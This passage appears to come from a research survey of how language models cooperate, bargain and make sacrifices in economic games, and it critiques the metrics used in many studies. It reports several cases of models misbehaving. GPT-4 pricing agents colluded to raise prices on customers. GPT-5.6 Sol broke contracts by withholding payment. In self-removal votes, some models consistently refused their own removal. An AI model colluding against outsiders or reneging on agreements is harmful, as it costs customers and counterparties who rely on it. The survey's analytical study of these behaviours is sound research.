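| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four changes can sustain full cooperation among selfish players. In practice, reputation did worst, partly because the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record.

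An LLM judge, GPT-5.2, classified the models' stated reasons. Under all these rules, the most common reasons for cooperating included maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. Stated reasons aren't always the real ones, but the ones given here match the instruction to maximise points and the calculation for grim trigger. The high payoffs under contracts and mediation are evidence of good rules and competent players rather than kindness.

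### Providers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by Felipe Affonso, combines results from ten games, including four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games, into one cooperation rate for each model. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds. Rates for the 25 models ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

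Those two models didn't face the same opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played both each other and fixed strategies such as tit for tat. Nine more expensive ones, including Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain. But the difference in opponents can't explain all of it, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 2.1 per cent of rounds that came right after its opponent had cooperated.

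Comparisons within the group of 16 are safer. OpenAI's Mini models cooperated less with each generation, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. Google's Flash models cooperated more with each generation, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 for Gemini 3.

Defection rose from 49.7 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 93.7 per cent with GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double. Affonso warns that a company replacing the first model with the second would get one that defects 33 times more often, but 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's.

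The responses to opponents tell us more than the overall rates.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Cooperates in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of games in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth. A selfish player would do the same if it expected to benefit from cooperating until the last round, when nobody can punish a defection. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in most games in the last round, whereas people do so in about 10 to 20 per cent. Affonso suggests that Opus may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but acknowledges that it may just not have applied backward induction. An average over all ten rounds would hide how differently the two models behaved in the last one.

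Affonso also compares the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger because they almost never forgive, but a forgiveness rate near zero fits tit for tat equally well. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to look at what the models do after an opponent returns to cooperating.

Llama 3.3 70B was the strangest case, cooperating in 14.3 per cent of rounds after its opponent cooperated and 22.2 per cent after its opponent defected. According to Affonso, this matches no known rule of thumb. But a player who values the other's points at half their own, and expects the opponent to repeat its last move, would also be more inclined to cooperate after defection than after cooperation in three of the study's four prisoner's dilemmas, including the one with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The rates alone can't show whether Llama was confused or mildly generous.

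### The same game in different units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game's incentives unchanged, so a player who cares only about points should play the same way. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, by The Anh Han and colleagues, tests this with penalties that the players try to keep low. A player's penalty is 0 for defecting alone, 2 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 10 for cooperating alone. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten constants between 0.01 and 1,000. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic, for a total of 10,000 games.

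| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |

Grok had both the lowest and the highest cooperation rates of the five models, so a researcher who tested only one scale could have ranked it as the least or the most cooperative, depending on the scale. Averaging the models together hides much of this variation. The average for all five moved by only 15 percentage points, because some models cooperated more as the numbers grew and others cooperated less.

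The effect of scale also varied with the language of the prompt. For each model, the gap between the lowest and highest rates was about twice as wide in some languages as in others, and English produced the widest gap for four of the five models. But we can't attribute this to language alone, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts also differed from the others in content. They listed the payoffs as penalties and then told the models to maximise their reward.

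Each model had a one-line persona, either cooperative or selfish, and Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more with the selfish one at both small and large payoffs. For Qwen3 the difference was 91 percentage points at the two smallest payoff scales and 68 at the rest. Misreading penalties as rewards might also explain this result. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but with the options' roles swapped, so the option that counts as cooperating would give a selfish player the higher payoff. Han and colleagues don't identify the cause.

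### A moral story around the payoffs

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) gave models a reason to think that defecting was wrong, which the games described so far mostly did not. Its framework, MoralSim, adapts GovSim's code to a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated public goods game with two players. Each game comes in a neutral version and in three business stories. In one story, two partners have signed a contract to report and pool their earnings, and cooperating means reporting honestly. In another, rival firms decide whether to respect users' privacy, and in the third, they decide whether to pay for a less polluting product.

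The prompt gave the models no explicit goal. In the main experiments, the opponent either always cooperated or always defected. The table gives results for five of the nine models, averaged over both games.

| Model | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral story | Relative payoff, neutral | Relative payoff, moral story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 79.8% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 66.3% | 43.1% |
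| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 80.0% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 99.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 100% | 91.5% |

All nine models cooperated more when the story presented cooperation as the right thing to do, though the size of the increase varied greatly. Backmann and colleagues call the cooperation rate a "morality score", but it could equally measure how readily a model does what a story presents as right, which it can do without giving any weight to the other player's payoff.

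They also report that payoffs fell as cooperation rose, but this follows from how they calculated relative payoff. They compared what the model earned in each round with the most and the least it could have earned against the opponent's actual move. Defecting always earns the most and cooperating the least, so a model that cooperates 68 per cent of the time must score about 32. For all nine models, the cooperation rate and relative payoff add up to between 98 and 101. The payoff columns therefore aren't independent evidence that acting morally lowered payoffs.

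The study's measure of reciprocity, "opponent alignment", has a similar weakness, because it can make a model that ignores its opponent look moderately responsive. It counts how often a model's action matches the opponent's previous one. Qwen3 never cooperated in the neutral games, but it scored 50 per cent because half of its opponents always defected.

All nine models also cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and less when a low payoff could end the simulation early. GPT-4o often contributed part of its money in the public goods game, which raised its average there. Its score dropped markedly when Backmann's team counted only full contributions as cooperation.

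### Do stronger models cooperate less?

GPT-4o appears in three of these studies, so it shows how much the design matters.

| Study | Goal in the prompt | Opponent | GPT-4o's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado, prisoner's dilemma | None | Described in the prompt, one round | 95% |
| Tewolde and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | Maximise own points | Another model, one round | about 50% |
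| Backmann and colleagues, neutral version | None | Fixed behaviour, repeated rounds | 20% |
| Backmann and colleagues, moral stories | None | Fixed behaviour, repeated rounds | 68% |

These differences are as large as many of the differences between models. Half of the opponents in the last two rows always defected, so a model that reciprocates had good reason to defect too. The first two rows have the same payoffs apart from a scaling factor of 100, but differ in the stated goal and in several other ways. Tewolde's team gave the actions neutral labels and let the models choose at random with stated probabilities, while Li and Shirado described cooperating as giving points to a partner.

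The evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation is strongest in single-round games, where a model only has to work out that defecting is the selfish choice. In Affonso's repeated games, reasoning made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in about 39 to 40 per cent of rounds whether or not it used extended reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 26.5 per cent with it and 28.5 per cent without it. In Backmann's neutral games, the reasoning model o3-mini cooperated exactly as often as GPT-4o, and it cooperated less often only when the prompt contained a moral story.

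Better reasoning can also favour cooperation when cooperating is in the agent's own interest. In CoopEval, GPT-4o did worst under mediation, at 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, while the three strongest entrants scored above 0.85. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best move and still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". Stronger models therefore do not always cooperate less. They seem to find the selfish move more reliably, and the rules determine whether that move is to cooperate.

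### Cooperation that rewards exploiters

A high cooperation rate isn't always good for a group. The table shows ten rounds of the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 against an opponent who always defects.

| Player's strategy | Cooperation rate | Player's points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 0 | 50 |
| Tit for tat | 10% | 9 | 14 |

Against an opponent who always defects, always cooperating gets a higher cooperation rate than tit for tat and a higher combined total for the two players, 50 points against 23. But it also teaches the opponent that defecting earns more points. An opponent who cooperated throughout would get 30 points against either player. Defecting instead earns the opponent 20 points more against the player who always cooperates, but 16 points fewer against tit for tat.

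Other models exploited GPT-4o in the single-round games in CoopEval. It averaged −0.13 on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects, while every newer model scored above zero. In the simulated population, GPT-4o died out, and the remaining models then earned less because they had nobody left to exploit. Conditional cooperation avoids this exploitation, so reciprocity is worth reporting alongside the overall cooperation rate.

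### Cooperation at others' expense

The payoff table includes only the players' payoffs, so players who always cooperate can still harm people outside the game. Price-fixing is the standard example. Suppose the players in the same game are two shops, and cooperating means keeping prices high. If both do so, their cooperation rate is 100 per cent and their combined profit rises from 2 to 6. But if customers lose 6, because they pay more and some stop buying, society is 2 worse off.

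In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over many rounds. The agents soon charged customers more than they would have under competition, though nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of the prompt affected how high the prices went. The agents' own notes suggested that they were avoiding a price war, which is the same logic as grim trigger.

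The same problem can arise inside a cooperation benchmark. Tewolde and colleagues present the traveller's dilemma as a game between two sellers, who cooperate fully when both set the highest price. Buyers have no payoff in the game, so the best possible score does not reflect their interests. The team warns that such cooperation can amount to collusion.

In MoralSim, cooperation between rival firms protects outsiders, because it means respecting users' privacy or polluting less. The payoffs don't include these outsiders, so the model learns about them only from the story. Most of the models cooperated most often in the contract story, where defecting harms only a business partner, and least often in the privacy story, where it harms users who aren't playing.

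## Compromise: concessions and agreements in bargaining

Bargainers usually face many deals that would leave both sides better off than no deal, and they disagree about which to choose. "Compromise" can refer to several ways of resolving that disagreement, each measured differently.

| Meaning of "compromise" | Measure |
|---|---|
| Moving from an opening position | Concession size (how far a player's offers move) and concession rate (how much of the distance to the player's limit each offer gives up) |
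| Meeting halfway | Distance between the deal and the midpoint |
| Reaching any deal | Agreement rate |
| Reaching a fair deal | Nash product (each side's gain over having no deal, multiplied together) |
| Taking turns | Alternation (how often the favoured player changes between rounds) |

These measures can rate the same deal differently. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $225,000 for a house, and a buyer will pay no more than $235,000. The seller opens at $240,000, the buyer opens at $225,000, and they settle on $228,000. The seller has conceded $12,000 and the buyer only $3,000. The price is $2,000 below the midpoint of their limits. The buyer pays $7,000 less than their limit, while the seller gets only $3,000 more than theirs. In thousands of dollars, the Nash product is 7 × 3 = 21, and the highest possible value is 5 × 5 = 25.

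### What each side gets without a deal

The Nash product depends on the disagreement payoffs, which are what the two sides get if the talks fail:

Nash product = (payoff of player 1 − disagreement payoff of player 1) × (payoff of player 2 − disagreement payoff of player 2).

Suppose two players divide a pie of 100. Without a deal, the first gets 40 and the second gets nothing.

| Deal | Gains over no deal | Nash product |
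|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 10, 50 | 500 |
| 70, 30 | 30, 30 | 900 |
| 90, 10 | 50, 10 | 500 |

A split of 70 and 30 gives the highest product because each player gets half of the 60 units that a deal adds to what they would otherwise have. Nash (1950) derived the rule in *The Bargaining Problem* from a few conditions, including that no other deal may be better for both players and that players in identical positions must gain equally. He assumed that the bargainers were equally skilled and knew each other's preferences.

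Not everyone would call 70 and 30 fair. The first player gets more only because they would do better without a deal, and the rule takes no account of how they came to have that advantage. Other reasonable conditions lead to other deals, as Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. Their rule gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could have gained. If neither player gets anything without a deal, but the second can use at most 50 of the 100 units, the Nash product is largest at 50 and 50. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives the first player about 67 and the second about 33. A researcher who scores fairness has to choose between such rules.

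### Why halfway can be a bad deal

When a deal covers several issues, splitting each one evenly can leave the players with much less than they could have gained. Suppose the first issue is worth 80 to player A and 20 to player B, and the second is worth 20 to A and 80 to B.

| Deal | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Split both issues equally | 40 + 10 = 50 | 10 + 40 = 50 |
| A gets the first issue, B the second | 80 | 80 |

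Both deals are equally fair, but the second gives each player 30 more. To reach it, A must concede nothing on the first issue and everything on the second, which may look stubborn to anyone scoring the issues one at a time.

In a similar example from Nash, Bill and Jack barter nine small possessions without money. In the deal with the highest product of gains, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept the ball, their gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall from 60 to 56.

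The midpoint causes a different problem when researchers calculate it from the players' demands instead of their true limits. Suppose two players divide 100 points and each demands 60. The midpoint gives each player 50. If the first player demands 90 instead, the midpoint gives that player 65 and the other 35. Both now appear to have conceded 25 points instead of 10, so the extreme demand gets the first player a larger share and a higher score for concession size.

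A label score for "compromise" does not account for the disagreement payoffs or the other deals that were available, and researchers need at least these to score a compromise. If the score rewards the agent for splitting each issue, it will favour payoffs of 50 and 50 over 80 and 80. In the example with disagreement payoffs of 40 and 0, it may penalise the first player for refusing an even split, although the Nash solution is 70 and 30.

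### How offers move

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, studied concessions in a house sale with the same limits as in the example above. They compared human negotiations with 100 negotiations for each of four small OpenAI models, all since superseded. The same model played both buyer and seller. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer at turn *x* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*).

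Here *b* is half the total distance the offers move, *a* is how quickly they move, *c* sets when they move fastest, and *d* is the value around which they move. The researchers used the curve to calculate a rigidity index, 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*), where *T* is the number of turns. A value near 1 means the player made nearly all of their concessions in a short burst, and a value near 0 means they conceded steadily.

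In natural-language negotiations, people's median price was $230,000, halfway between the buyer's and seller's limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole gain. The medians for o4-mini and GPT-4.1-nano were $226,300 and $228,500. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models fix on extreme prices. But the buyer prompts printed in the paper, from a follow-up experiment, set the buyer's target at $225,000. If the main experiment used the same target, a model that insisted on that price as the buyer was following instructions.

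The rigidity index is also easy to misread because it describes when a player's offers move, not how far. A player who concedes very little, but does so steadily, can therefore appear flexible. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers scored 0.008, which suggests great flexibility, but their offers centred on $225,000 and they usually bought at that price.

In the follow-up experiment, the team varied how badly each side needed a deal. Models often conceded more when they were in the stronger position. When o4-mini's buyer had other houses to choose from and no hurry, its median price was $235,000, the most it could pay. The median fell to $225,000 when the prompt left out the description of the house and its neighbourhood, including the number of bedrooms, so generosity is unlikely to explain the extra $10,000.

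Conceding can also be in a player's own interest. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, introduce TERMS-Bench, in which agents bargain over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. For comparison, they tested simple programs that, with each offer, conceded a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their limit. When a deal was possible, the program that conceded 30 per cent each time captured 39 per cent of the available gain on average, compared with 27 per cent for the one that conceded 1 per cent.

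### Agreement is the easy part

The 13 language models tested on TERMS-Bench nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, except for GPT-4o-mini, which did so 52 per cent of the time. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest agreement rate, at 99.9 per cent, but captured only 52 per cent of the available gain. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed in 99.3 per cent of cases and captured 69 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with similar deal rates can differ greatly in bargaining ability.

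TERMS-Bench measures how well an agent bargains for its own side, so a high score doesn't mean that the agent compromises well. In the deals they reached, Doubao kept about 52% of the gain on average and Claude kept about 70%, with the rest going to the simulated player. A researcher interested in fairness might reverse the benchmark's ranking and put Doubao above Claude.

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, which measures both sides' gains. Its 160 tasks include shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flat rentals, and agents negotiate price as well as terms such as delivery time or lease length. Changing the price only moves money between buyer and seller, but changing the other terms can create value, as in the example with two issues.

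Few negotiations ran out of time (0.6 to 8.2 per cent, depending on the model), but the agreed contracts captured on average only 57 to 67 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain. Liu and colleagues counted a deal as fair and efficient if it came close to the greatest joint gain and the product of the two sides' shares of that gain was at least 0.20. The highest possible product is 0.25, so an efficient deal could still pass with a split of about 72 to 28. Even so, only 8.1 per cent of GPT-5.4's agreements and 8.5 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's passed, and no model exceeded 8.9 per cent. Claude reached efficient deals more often than GPT-5.4 (21.2 per cent against 14.5), but more of Claude's were too lopsided to pass.

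The models may be less successful than their low timeout rates suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's agreements achieved 67 per cent of the possible joint gain on average. This falls to 54 per cent across all tasks when failed negotiations and deals that leave one side worse off count as zero. Only 0.6 per cent of its negotiations timed out, far too few to explain the drop, so some of its agreements were probably worse for one side than no deal.

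### Deals worse than no deal

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, found that newer models sometimes agree to deals that leave them worse off than walking away. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated catering contracts, with one model as the customer and another, or a second copy of the same one, as the supplier. Of 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement, but 15.1 per cent of the deals left an agent worse off. This estimate assumes that each side keeps to the contract as long as the other does.

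Uncertainty was the main difficulty. Ingredient prices could change, and food could spoil or go missing on the way to the supplier. In four of the six settings, all nine pairings of models reached deals that benefited both sides on average. In one of the most uncertain settings, only three pairings did. A simple program that gradually lowered its demands found such deals in that setting, so they were possible.

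Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report better results for strong models. They ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The models reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations, but the weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of its negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest never did. Their prompts included the payoff formulas, while the models negotiating catering contracts had to work out an agreement's effects over several weeks. Strong models may therefore recognise a bad deal when they can calculate its payoffs directly, but miss one whose value depends on later events.

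In a third of TERMS-Bench's negotiations, the seller's minimum price is higher than the buyer's maximum, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off. The right outcome in these negotiations is no deal, so a higher agreement rate is worse. Only Qwen3.6-Plus reached any agreements in them, in 0.17 per cent of cases.

### Threats and other people's money

A concession can reward a threat. In the example with disagreement payoffs of 40 and 0, suppose the second player can credibly threaten to destroy the first player's 40 if the talks fail. Both disagreement payoffs are then zero, and the Nash solution moves from 70 and 30 to 50 and 50. The concession shifts 20 units from the first player to the second, exactly as a gift of 20 would. Conceding may also encourage the second player to threaten someone else, a harm that the two players' payoffs don't include.

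In TERMS-Bench, most models captured the smallest share of the gain against opponents that bargained hard and used pressuring language. These opponents also made tougher offers, so we can't attribute the whole loss to their language. Friendly language may also lower a model's share. All 13 models captured 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points less when the opponent's messages contained clues to its attitude. Zhang and colleagues think warm messages lead models to concede too much, while hostile messages lead them to bargain less steadily.

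When an agent bargains for someone else, its concessions cost that person money, as gifts do. Liang and Xu also found that an agent may concede in one role and not in another. The buyer received 70 per cent of the gain on average when Alibaba's Qwen models played both sides, and 40 per cent when OpenAI's models did. Qwen was therefore more generous than OpenAI's models as a seller but less generous as a buyer. When selling to other companies' models, the strongest Qwen model kept only 27 per cent of the gain.

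An agent's owner can also influence its concessions. In the same study, the patience the prompt assigned to each side accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experiment deliberately introduced. An agent that concedes quickly may simply have a prompt that assigns it little patience.

Refusing a deal can also protect the agent's owner. Liu and colleagues had a scripted buyer offer the full asking price but add an extreme condition, such as the right to a refund for a hundred years. In this small test, sellers based on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B consistently rejected such conditions. A score based only on agreement would count those refusals as failures.

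### The case for settling

When conflict is harmful, even an unfair agreement can be valuable. In the first pie example, the players lose 60 units between them if they fail to agree, so both are better off with a split of 95 and 5 than with no deal. People outside the talks may have even more at stake, as patients might when hospital staff and managers negotiate to avoid a strike.

Delay can also leave both players worse off, even when one wins a larger share. Suppose a pie of 100 shrinks by a tenth in each round. If a player refuses 45 now and wins 60 per cent of the pie three rounds later, that player gets only 43.7, and the other player's payoff falls from 55 to 29.2. In Liang and Xu's experiment, models took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. At the rates of loss the researchers assumed, the delay used up 21 to 34 per cent of the possible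 gain. But faster agreement isn't always better, because the strongest models took longer than the weakest and reached more efficient deals before losses from delay were counted.

The Nash product doesn't fully capture the value of avoiding a breakdown. It is zero when the talks fail, but also when one player gains 60 and the other gains nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore add a bonus for reaching a deal:

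score = 0.99^(rounds − 1) × (20 + 80*Q*),

where *Q* is the Nash product scaled to run from 0 to 1. An immediate deal that gives one side the whole gain scores 20, while a failed negotiation scores about −2.6. A deal that leaves either side worse off than no deal doesn't earn the bonus.

The size of the bonus depends on how bad one judges failure to be, and it can affect close rankings. GPT-5.4 beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the full score (35.6 against 34.8), but Claude is slightly ahead on the Nash product alone.

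An agreement is also worth little unless both sides keep it. Sajja and colleagues tested whether models would keep contracts written by the researchers. In one test, the prompt told GPT-5.6 Sol to maximise its own payoff as a customer, and the supplier kept its side of the contract. The model broke the contract in 90 per cent of games, usually by withholding the final payment after all the food had arrived. Models broke contracts much less often when the prompt forbade doing so or mentioned future dealings, but their own payoffs also fell.

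### Taking turns

Players who meet repeatedly can compromise by taking turns. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. Suppose the player who gets their favourite earns 10 and the other earns 6, while both get nothing if they choose differently. Over ten rounds, they earn 100 and 60 if they always choose player 1's favourite, or 80 each if they alternate. The total is 160 either way, so only a measure of how the players share it can distinguish the two patterns.

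People often learn to alternate in this game, but GPT-4 didn't when Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. It kept choosing its own favourite, even when its partner alternated. With the payoffs above, a player who does this matches an alternating partner in only half the rounds and earns 50 points over ten rounds instead of 80, and the partner also earns less.

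Players may find it easier to compromise when they can see what the other is about to do. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes an experiment with the "battle of the exes", in which two people must choose different options, one of which pays more. Pairs took turns more often when they moved towards their choices on a screen and could watch each other before committing.

Two players can coordinate perfectly in a repeated battle of the sexes even if one of them gets their favourite outcome every time, so high coordination doesn't show that players take turns. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents coordinated almost perfectly by the end of this game, while Llama 3.1 405B pairs remained largely uncoordinated.

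Researchers can measure turn-taking more directly by checking whether the higher earner changes from one round to the next. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), where pairs of agents repeatedly negotiated the same allocation, the higher earner changed between consecutive rounds 16.3 per cent of the time. The higher earner alternated throughout four rounds in only 2.2 per cent of games. A low rate can still be fair, because two players who earn the same amount in every round score zero.

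A high alternation score can also mislead if it is calculated for each player separately. *Snowdrift* is a game in which each player would rather let the other do a necessary job, but both do worst if nobody does it. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), pairs of Qwen agents played ten rounds of the game without exchanging messages. In 583 of 600 pairs, both agents switched actions after every round, which gave each of them a perfect alternation score. But only 69 of those pairs took turns, while in the other 514 both agents did the job in one round and neither did it in the next.

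## Sacrifice: paying a cost for someone else

In terms of payoffs, a sacrifice is an action that lowers the actor's payoff and raises someone else's, compared with a stated alternative. An agent that gives away power it will never need, as agents could in the plentiful version of Mohammadi and Yavari's survival game, isn't making a sacrifice, because its own payoff doesn't fall. Nor is an agent that throws away its own points when nobody else benefits.

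In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents negotiate their places in a shared queue. In one case, an agent running on GLM-5.2 had made the highest bid but voted to put a rival first. The rival needed 175 seconds and had less than one second to spare before its deadline. The first agent expected to finish with about 163 seconds to spare even if it waited, and called the wait safe. Its vote was a small sacrifice only if finishing early, and not just on time, adds to its payoff.

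Whether an act is a sacrifice depends on the payoff the actor can expect over the whole game. A player who gives up 10 points now and expects 15 back next round is investing, and much of the cooperation in repeated games is of this kind. A risk taken in hope of gain isn't a sacrifice either. Suppose a player puts 10 points into a venture that has an even chance of returning 30 points each to that player and one other. The player can expect to gain 5 points on average, so losing the 10 points if the venture fails is a lost bet rather than a sacrifice.

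### What the cost buys

The simplest score for sacrifice would be the amount the actor gives up. The following two actions show why that is a poor measure.

| Actor's payoff | Other player's payoff | Total payoff | Weight on the other's payoff that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90 | +30 | −60 | more than 3 |
| −10 | +30 | +20 | more than 1/3 |

If the score counts only the points an agent gives up, the first action scores nine times as high as the second, even though both give the other player 30 points and the first reduces the pair's combined total by 60.

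As the last column shows, a player must care a great deal about the other player to knowingly give up 90 for a benefit of 30. But a model that makes this choice may have miscalculated, so a very large sacrifice can also be a sign of confusion.

### Moving to a worse neighbourhood

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) classifies actions by both changes. Its 225 agents, all running on the same model, live in nine city blocks that hold up to 50 agents each. An agent's utility (its satisfaction, which serves as its payoff) rises from 0 in an empty block to 1 in a half-full one, then falls to 0.5 in a full one. In each round, an agent can stay or move.

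Suppose an agent leaves a block of 26 residents for a block of 19. Its utility falls by 0.18, from 0.98 to 0.80. The 25 neighbours it leaves gain 0.02 each and the 19 it joins gain 0.04 each, for a total of 1.26. Li and colleagues call such a move an "altruistic sacrifice", because the agent loses and the total for all agents rises. Their test is stricter than the definition above because it requires the total to rise. Losing 90 to give someone 30 would count as "lose-lose".

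The table shows the share of moves classed as altruistic or egoistic, with and without a public message board. Egoistic moves lower the total without any loss to the mover.

| Model | Altruistic, no board | Altruistic, board | Egoistic, no board | Egoistic, board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.3% | 2.7% | 14.5% | 12.7% |
| o3-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
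| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 53.8% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the first three models, all since superseded, are "adaptive egoists" that become more altruistic when they can communicate, and that the last three are inherently altruistic. The figures support a difference between the groups, but a less clear one. With the message board, o3-mini still made no altruistic moves, and DeepSeek-V3.1 made far fewer than without it. The altruistic column also includes moves that cost the agent nothing. Some percentages may be based on very few moves, since Gemini's results without the board are consistent with a total of only 13. The prompt told every agent to consider both its own utility and the total, so an agent that gave weight to the total was following instructions.

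Another problem is that the agents recovered their losses. With Gemini and both DeepSeek models, the agents ended up evenly spread, 25 to a block, which gives every agent the maximum utility of 1. The agent in the example would have gone from 0.98 to 0.80 and then to 1. It still took a temporary loss that it could have avoided by letting others move, but an agent that foresaw the outcome could have regarded the move as an investment.

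### Paying to punish

Costly punishment means paying to lower the payoff of someone who has broken a norm. Suppose four players share a pot in which each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player. One player contributes nothing, so another pays 1 token to take 3 away from that player. The players' combined payoff immediately falls by 4 tokens, and the punishment can't be distinguished from spite from that round alone.

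If the punished player contributes 10 tokens in the next round, that player loses 6 and the other three gain 4 each. The total rises by 6, which more than makes up for the punishment. But the punisher spent 1 token and gained 4, and so made a profit. Punishing is a sacrifice only if others benefit and the punisher doesn't recover the cost, for example because the punisher is about to leave the group. The punishments in the judging experiment by Zhou's team weren't sacrifices, because nobody in the game benefited from them.

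Economists use *strong reciprocity* to mean a willingness to punish others at one's own expense without expecting material reward. Li and colleagues apply the term to Gemini's public messages about accepting a small personal loss for a large collective gain. Those messages don't fit their own definition, because the agents could not punish anyone.

### Voting for one's own removal

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, extended GovSim, the fishing simulation, so that five agents could write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under them. A law could limit catches, share out savings or remove an agent from the group.

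To test what influences these votes, Rehm also asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to vote on one of the game's laws in a single prompt, outside the game. The law permanently removes one named agent, and in half the trials that agent is the voter. In the harshest version, the lake yields 28 fish per round and each agent needs 7, so the lake can support four agents but not five. Rehm then added different notes to the start of the prompt. The table shows how often the models voted for their own removal, based on 80 votes for each note.

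| Note added to the prompt | Voted for own removal |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Duty to the community | 91% |
| Duty to the community, and the removed agent will not survive | 74% |
| The removed agent leaves for another profession | 42% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 22% |
| Removal requires a proven violation and a prior warning | 14% |
| Own survival comes first | 2.5% |

The notes behind the swing from 2.5 to 91 per cent are each several sentences long and amount to instructions, although Rehm attributes the swing to a single sentence. The community note calls willingness to make hard choices a virtue and promises that sacrifice will be rewarded through the community's survival, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do. The two extreme results mainly show that the models follow the instructions in a note, as they did with the role descriptions in Phelps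 and Russell's experiment.

The votes without a note are better evidence of the models' defaults. The models accepted their own removal 4 per cent of the time when the lake could easily feed everyone and 34 per cent of the time when it couldn't, so they were more willing to be removed when this could save someone. The rates varied widely between models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 never accepted their own removal without a note.

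How much a voter gives up by leaving depends on what would happen if the law failed. Suppose the agents would then limit their catch to 28 fish and one of the five, chosen at random, would starve. A voter who leaves gives up an 80 per cent chance of survival, and each of the other four agents' chances rises by 20 percentage points, so the expected number of survivors stays the same. If the agents would instead overfish until everyone starved, the voter gives up nothing by leaving and may save the other four. Rehm's full games were closer to the second case, since on average fewer than one of the five agents remained at the end under similar scarcity.

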